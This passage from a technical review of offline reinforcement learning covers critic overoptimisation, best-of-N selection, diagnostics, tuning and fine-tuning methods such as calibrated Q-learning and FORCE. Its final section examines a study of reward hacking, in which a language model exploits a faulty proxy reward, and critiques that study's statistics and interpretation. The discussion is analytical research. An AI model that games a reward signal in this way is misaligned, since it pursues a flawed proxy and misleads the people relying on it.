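The conditions in the OGBench experiments may have favoured a positive correlation. The datasets held 100 million transitions, so the critic was trained on many different actions in similar situations. The clones had also learned from data of mixed quality, so their samples differed in ways that affected success. MolmoAct2 had learned from demonstrations and usually succeeded, which left fewer real differences for a critic to detect. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

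In the two-cube results, best-of-2 raised success from 5% to 69%, although its KL divergence is at most 0.19 nats per decision. Small useful preferences can therefore add up quickly over an episode, which makes a comparable collapse from a harmful preference less surprising.

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

A simple precaution is to subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity before choosing the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for language models. A reward model scores each answer, and a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. Its predictions should be poor for answers unlike those in its training data. The selection score is

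reward model's score − λ · squared prediction error

The idea comes from exploration methods for online reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching situations where such a predictor fails. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign. They trained the predictor on answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then sampled up to 512 answers per test question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

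| Questions | Selection rule | Best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | With penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | With penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics, and on a harder set of mathematics problems, ignoring the reward model and selecting answers by the penalty alone worked best. Familiar answers tended to follow the required format and give a direct solution, so familiarity was itself a good guide to correctness. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

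The choice of features mattered, since predicting the output of a random network, as is standard in exploration, helped much less. A predictor that fitted its training features more closely did worse at selection, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar answers too well. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, the expected advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N).

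A robot could use the same kind of score, with a predictor trained on the critic's features for recorded chunks. If rare, overrated candidates cause the slow decline that Lin and colleagues saw at large N, this should help. It would help much less with a critic that consistently ranks slightly harmful but ordinary chunks too high, because a penalty on unfamiliar chunks would rarely reject them.

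## Detecting overoptimisation and correcting it with new data

None of the penalties, constraints and budgets described so far guarantees that optimisation against the critic will stop before the critic's errors outweigh the gains, so users need to check the policy for overoptimisation. Some checks need only the training log and the dataset. The more informative ones require running the policy, which also produces data that can be used to correct the critic.

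### Four signs and what each can miss

The easiest sign to check is a predicted value higher than any return in the dataset. This isn't conclusive, because a policy that stitches together good parts of several runs can achieve a higher return than any of them. The largest possible return is a firmer limit. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so a critic that predicts 150 is certainly wrong. Inflated values don't show that the policy has got worse, however. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the critic had learned Q(a) = a, the critic's average score passes 1, the highest true value of any action, at τ = 1, but the policy keeps improving until τ = 2. A pessimistic critic can also rank the actions wrongly while keeping every value below the limit.

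The next check compares the predicted return with the return the policy earns in trial runs. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points after ten runs and 5 after a hundred. Without trial runs, the only returns available are those of the behaviour policy, which test the critic only on recorded actions, where it is least likely to be wrong. The gap between predicted and earned return can also mislead. It can be large when the critic does no harm, because a critic that overrates everything by the same amount causes no wrong decisions. There can also be no overestimate when the policy is poor. With the strongest penalty in the Gaussian example, the critic scored the policy at 0.25 and the policy earned 0.44, but the best action was worth 1.

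A third sign of overoptimisation is that the policy's actions fall outside the range of the behaviour policy's actions, which can be estimated as the region containing 95% of samples from a behaviour-cloned policy. This check wrongly flags good actions that are rare, and it misses sequences of ordinary actions that together make a task fail, as probably happened to MolmoAct2 with best-of-4 selection.

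How much a given departure matters also depends on the task. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher et al., 2026) studies ways to steer a policy whose weights are frozen. One baseline shifts each action a single step along a critic's gradient. At an average KL divergence of about 1 from the original policy, this baseline still earned 4,526 on HalfCheetah with a reward that favoured speed, but 21 on Hopper with medium-expert data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a small error can end it early.

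Their main method multiplies the frozen policy's density, raised to a power α, by that of a second policy raised to 1 − α. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, an α of 0.9 reduced the return from 4,920 to 78 when the second policy aimed for speed. Even a high α can leave the second policy with a large influence because, for Gaussian policies, the combined mean weights each policy's mean by its exponent divided by its variance. If the second policy's variance is a tenth of the first's, it gets 53% of the weight at α = 0.9. A user should therefore measure the distance between the resulting actions rather than infer it from α.

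The last check is to vary τ, or N in best-of-N, and see how performance changes. A success rate that rises and then falls is the most direct evidence of overoptimisation, but every point on the curve requires trial runs. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) mapped this sensitivity for four offline methods that learn to reach any goal and extract their policies by advantage weighting. They ran each method with 64 combinations of learning rate and τ, using five seeds per combination. The table gives each method's best success rate and the share of combinations that came within 10% of it, both in percent.

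| Method | Medium AntMaze, best | Share near best | Scene with drawer and buttons, best | Share near best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 83 | 66 | 19 | 3 |
| Quasimetric RL | 84 | 59 | 22 | 8 |
| Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning | 70 | 3 | 87 | 47 |
| Goal-conditioned implicit V-learning | 74 | 3 | 73 | 41 |

Randomly chosen settings would usually work well in the maze for the first two methods and badly for the last two, although the best scores differ by only 14 points. The shares probably overstate how well the methods tolerate poorly chosen settings, because training ran in four phases and every combination in a later phase started from a checkpoint from the best combination in the previous phase.

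A flat curve is not always reassuring, because the policy may hardly follow the critic or may perform poorly throughout the sweep. The sweep may also start at too large an N, as MolmoAct2's did at N = 4. Good diagnostic scores do not guarantee success either. In the scene task, quasimetric RL ranked goals that a run actually reached above random goals more reliably than implicit Q-learning did, but its best success rate was 22%, compared with 87% for implicit Q-learning.

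### A simulated tumour treatment

*Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (Dimitrov and Spigler, September 2026) describes a failure that several of these checks could easily miss. The study simulated a tumour with differential equations for drug-sensitive cells, resistant cells and accumulated toxicity. The drug kills only the sensitive cells, which limit the resistant cells' growth by competing with them. Giving the maximum dose every day therefore helps the resistant cells, and it also exceeds the toxicity limit.

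Dimitrov and Spigler count a treatment as a cure if the tumour stays below 5% of the largest size its surroundings can support for 200 days in a row, with resistant cells in the minority. A brief crash in the sensitive cells can satisfy the usual five-day criterion. Optimal-control theory suggests the general form of a good schedule, and they built a controller that follows it:

1. Give no drug until competition has reduced the resistant cells to below 100,000.
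2. Give the full dose for as long as the predicted toxicity stays within the limit.
3. Hold the tumour down with a quarter of the full dose.

A policy cloned from 500 runs of this controller cured the simulated patient in all 30 test episodes. Dimitrov and Spigler then fine-tuned it with soft actor-critic, an online algorithm with a bonus for randomness. The cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 gradient steps in all 15 runs (three seeds for each of five bonus sizes). An algorithm without the bonus failed in the same way. Versions that penalised the squared distance from the clone, with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, also failed this way.

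The fine-tuned policy gave a low dose from the first day and kept the sensitive cells at about 30% of capacity for all 700 days. It never cured anyone, but it kept the tumour stable, with about 276,000 resistant cells at the end compared with 21 million under constant full dosing. Compared only with constant full dosing, the policy would look like a success, but the reference controller showed that a cure was possible.

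#### What the 96% figure measures

To test whether the critic was responsible, Dimitrov and Spigler followed the controller along a curative path and used the critic of one collapsed policy to score that policy's action and the controller's action in each state. The critic scored the collapsed policy's action higher in 96% of states, and in 94.8% over ten random starting conditions. The average difference was 1.26, and it was largest in the maintenance phase, where the dose has to be precise. The reward for a cure was 10,000, so a check on the overall size of the critic's values would hardly reveal a difference this small.

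The figure is weaker evidence of a faulty critic than it seems. Training pushes a policy towards actions that its critic scores highly, so the policy's own action should usually score higher, whether or not the critic is right. The critic also estimates the return from taking one action and then following the current policy. If that policy would abandon the cure afterwards, one correct dose may bring only cost and toxicity. The critic could therefore be accurate about the collapsed policy and still rank the controller's dose lower. Showing that the critic was wrong would require running the simulator from those states, taking each action once, letting the collapsed policy continue, and comparing the returns.

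The speed of the collapse suggests another explanation, that the critic had not learned enough to guide the policy. Cloning trains the policy but not the critic. The demonstrations lasted about 316 days on average, with the reward for a cure at the end. The target network moved 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update, so it lagged by about 200 updates. In 1,000 updates, bootstrapping alone could carry the value of a cure back by only a few days, although generalisation within the network might spread it further. The early updates therefore probably followed a critic that had learned little about the value of the maintenance dose.

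The fine-tuning collected new experience in the simulator throughout, so the failure was not purely offline. It shows that new data does not always rescue a policy, at least within 30,000 updates. It is unclear how far this result generalises, because it comes from one set of equations with one set of parameters and three training seeds per condition, and Dimitrov and Spigler did not test methods designed for the move from offline to online training. The clone's success was also limited. Its cure rate fell to 5% with slight noise in its observations (a standard deviation of 0.05), while the controller still cured every patient with twice as much noise.

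### Why a critic cannot grade the policy it trained

Dimitrov and Spigler could measure directly how well a remedy worked. Offline, the critic's score is an unreliable substitute because the policy's actions were selected for that score. In the earlier example of ten actions with a true value of 0 and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring action gets an average score of 1.54 from the critic used to select it. A second critic with independent errors would give the same action an average score of 0, its true value.

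Hossain and colleagues follow this principle in their offline diagnostics. They grade policies with a held-out critic, which they train with a different random seed and data split and never use while building a policy. When they instead graded policies with the critic used to build them, the methods that maximise that critic's score ranked highest by construction, and risk measures based on the same critic became meaningless for those methods.

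As with ensembles, a second critic removes only the errors that the two critics do not share. In the Gaussian example, a critic trained on a new sample from μ would overestimate the policy's value at τ = 4 as much as the first one did.

Hossain and colleagues tested some policies both with the held-out critic and in the simulator, and their results show how large the remaining error can be. One policy had random weights, and another combined this random policy with the frozen one but stayed close to the frozen one. Averaged over four datasets and three reward weightings, the held-out critic gave the random policy 73% of the combined policy's score. In the simulator, the random policy earned only 6% of what the combined policy earned (about 86 versus about 1,500). The held-out critic scores one action in each recorded state, so it does not account for the unfamiliar states that a bad policy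 reaches after many such actions. Hossain and colleagues rely only on simulator runs for their main claims.

Low training error also does not guarantee that a critic's gradient will be useful, because the gradient step depends on the critic's slope, which training error does not measure. Of the four critics trained for gradient steps, the one for medium Hopper data had the smallest training error, 2.6% of its average value. Following its gradient still reduced Hopper's speed-weighted return to 37, even at the mildest setting tested. The HalfCheetah critic had the largest error, 4.0%, but its gradient was the most useful of the four.

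### Tuning as hidden online learning

If no critic can be trusted to choose τ, the alternative is to run each candidate policy and keep the best one. This is effectively online learning, because the search uses rewards from the environment to improve the final policy, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. Trying 30 settings for 100 episodes each takes 3,000 episodes of interaction.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting how good a result one can expect after trying B policies. Suppose a search has produced N policies with returns V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V_N. If a user draws B of them at random and keeps the best, the expected return is

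Σᵢ Vᵢ · [ (i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B ]

The term in brackets is the probability that policy i is the best of the B draws. With three policies whose returns are 0, 50 and 100, the expected return is 50 for B = 1, 72 for B = 2 and 83 for B = 3. A paper that reports only the best policy would give 100.

Applied to published results for Hopper, the calculation reverses a ranking:

| Method | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 8 | B = 30 | Settings tried |
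|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |

The usual way of reporting results would put conservative Q-learning 653 points ahead of cloning, but cloning was slightly better when four or fewer policies could be tried. Part of the apparent lead reflects a search ten times as large. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own experiments on energy management, finance and an industrial control problem, with the same number of settings for each method. Cloning was again competitive when few policies could be tried.

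#### A fixed number of test episodes

The formula assumes that a user can measure each policy's average return exactly. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, drop this assumption and count single episodes. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so changing a range for a new task makes it a different method.

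Their procedure trains 20 policies with settings drawn from that range, then repeatedly picks eight of them and simulates a tuning session. A bandit algorithm chooses the next policy to run, favouring those with high average returns so far and those with few trials. After each episode, the procedure records the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. Each curve averages 500 sessions.

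No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was the best method for at least one number of episodes on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning was on four. Three methods that train on a learned model of the environment did not beat behaviour cloning on any dataset outside locomotion, for any number of episodes. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion.

Extra testing sometimes made the choice of policy worse. Among ReBRAC policies trained on medium Hopper data, Jackson and colleagues found a group, which they call distractor policies, with a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always earns 90, while each distractor earns 100 in 30% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 44. If the user runs each policy once and keeps the highest scorer, a distractor is chosen 30% of the time when there is one and 92% of the time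 when there are seven. Running the same policies for more episodes eventually corrects the mistake, but a user with a small budget may stop before then.

Neither comparison includes a diffusion or flow policy. The problem is probably at least as serious for these policies, since the best τ for adjoint matching varied widely between OGBench tasks. Testing another N or guidance weight at sampling time requires no retraining, but each test still requires running episodes.

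### How new interaction repairs the critic

The episodes have to be run anyway, so it makes sense to learn from them too. A few well-chosen transitions can resolve ambiguities that remain in a large dataset. For example, the earlier critics Q₁ = u + 0.75v and Q₂ = u − 0.75v agreed on all the data, which lay on the line v = 0. If one is right, a single action with v = 0.2 distinguishes them, because their predictions differ by 0.3 there.

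As in ordinary online learning, the policy also tends to try the actions that the critic overrates. In the Gaussian example, suppose the policy at τ = 4 adds as many new actions as the dataset already holds. The best-fitting straight line through the combined data has a slope of 0, so the critic no longer assigns higher values to larger actions. A straight line still can't represent the true optimum at a = 2. New data corrects errors caused by missing experience, but not errors caused by a critic too simple to fit the data.

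The drawback of correcting overoptimisation with new data is that the policy has to make its mistakes in the real world. Performance often drops sharply at the start of online training, and too much pessimism during offline training is one cause.

#### Calibrated Q-learning

Suppose the behaviour policy succeeds half the time from some state, while the offline policy has found an action absent from the dataset that succeeds 70% of the time. Conservative Q-learning may have pushed this action's value down to 0.1. Online, the robot tries another action, which succeeds 30% of the time, and the critic correctly learns a value of about 0.3. Because the better action's value is still far too low, the worse action now scores higher, so the policy switches to it and success falls from 70% to 30%.

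Calibrated Q-learning, which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the term that lowers the policy's actions. Its penalty on the critic is

α · [ average of max( Q(s,a), Q^μ(s,a) ) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s,a) over recorded actions ]

where Q^μ is the value of the behaviour policy. While an action's score is above Q^μ, the first term pushes it down as before. Once the score drops below, the maximum equals Q^μ, which does not depend on the critic, and the push stops. In the example, the good action would stay near 0.5, so the action worth 0.3 could not overtake it.

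The change gives only limited protection. A new action worth 0.6 could still overtake the good one, although the drop would then be only 10 points. It removes a downward push on an action's value, but the TD loss can still lower that value further. It also does not address new actions that the critic overrates.

#### FORCE and the warm-up

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE*, build on calibrated Q-learning to fine-tune vision-language-action models. They first distil the model's action generator into a one-step policy. Training then has three stages:

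1. Train the critic offline with calibrated Q-learning, and the policy with a mixture of cloning and the critic's gradient.
2. Let the policy collect a small batch of its own runs, add them to the demonstrations, and continue the same kind of training on both. The cloning term copies only successful runs.
3. Train online with the ordinary TD loss, drawing half of each batch from demonstrations and successful runs and half from all of the policy's own runs.

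The second stage is a warm-up before the main online training, and it gives the critic data from the states the policy visits. The tumour experiment had no warm-up.

In the third stage, the policy also learns from its own proposed actions. For a state from its own runs, it proposes several actions, and the critic scores them. If their average score is higher than that of the action the robot took, the policy imitates the proposals that score at or above the average, with more weight on the highest. Otherwise it imitates the action taken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of monotonic improvement, but the improvement is in the critic's score. Discarding the proposals that score below average raises the average even when the critic is wrong.

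On six simulated manipulation tasks, with three seeds, conservative Q-learning averaged 15.7% success and calibrated Q-learning 45.2%. The strongest earlier method, without human help, reached 71.1%. FORCE reached 82.3% with Octo, a small pretrained model, and 86.9% with π₀, a larger one. The higher success rate of calibrated Q-learning over conservative Q-learning is consistent with calibration preventing damage, but calibrated Q-learning still scored zero on two of the tasks.

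In the ablations, performance without the warm-up fell as soon as online training started. Averaged over four tasks, the policy reached 80% success after 20,000 environment steps without the warm-up and 13,500 with it.

On a real robot arm, the average success rate over six tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, rose from 48.3% before online training to 98.3% after it, with five tasks at 100%. The average number of steps per attempt fell from 115 to 39, and nobody had to intervene to correct the robot. The policy therefore learned a great deal from its own attempts, but the hardware experiments had no version without the calibration or the warm-up, so we can't tell how much either contributed on the real robot.

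### Whether offline pessimism makes reward hacking worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues make a stronger claim against pessimism in *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026). They argue that the more conservative a language model's offline training is, the more the model exploits a faulty reward model afterwards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimisation. The method's coefficient β sets how close the model stays to its starting point, so β corresponds to 1/τ.

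Models produced with three values of β were then trained online on school mathematics problems. An ensemble of three smaller reward models supplied the proxy reward, and the share of correct final answers served as the true reward. Each reward was divided by its value at the start of training. The damage score is the sum of the gaps between the two scaled rewards over training, counting only points where the proxy was higher. It was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

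In total, the paper tests three settings, with one policy model on one task. It does not report the number of seeds or any error bars. It reports a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three points cannot reach that level of significance, because three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six. The paper also fits a power law with three free parameters to the same three points, and such a curve would pass through them almost regardless of the underlying relationship.

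The damage score has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of the training, which by Sahoo and colleagues' definition means that the true reward had risen more, relative to its start, than the proxy had. They interpret it as the opposite, with the proxy overestimating true performance. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the model answered nothing correctly in the first batch and about 36% correctly later, because the calculation would divide by a number close to 0.0000001. In that case, the run's low damage score would reflect an unlucky first batch and be weak evidence about reward hacking.

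Most of the measurements also conflict with the proposed mechanism, in which conservative training makes the model's answers less varied and therefore less like the reward model's training data. The randomness of the three models' outputs was almost identical before online training, and during it the most conservative model became slightly more random and its answers were closer to that data. The appendix derives that randomness should increase with β, but the paper concludes the reverse from that derivation. The only measurement that fits the mechanism is disagreement within the reward ensemble, which rose with β from 1.80 to 2.09.

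The online stage also differed between the runs, because its penalty for moving away from the offline model was proportional to β as well. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of a stronger online penalty. A convincing test would keep the online penalty fixed, run several seeds at each of five or more values of β, and report the plain accuracy alongside the proxy reward.
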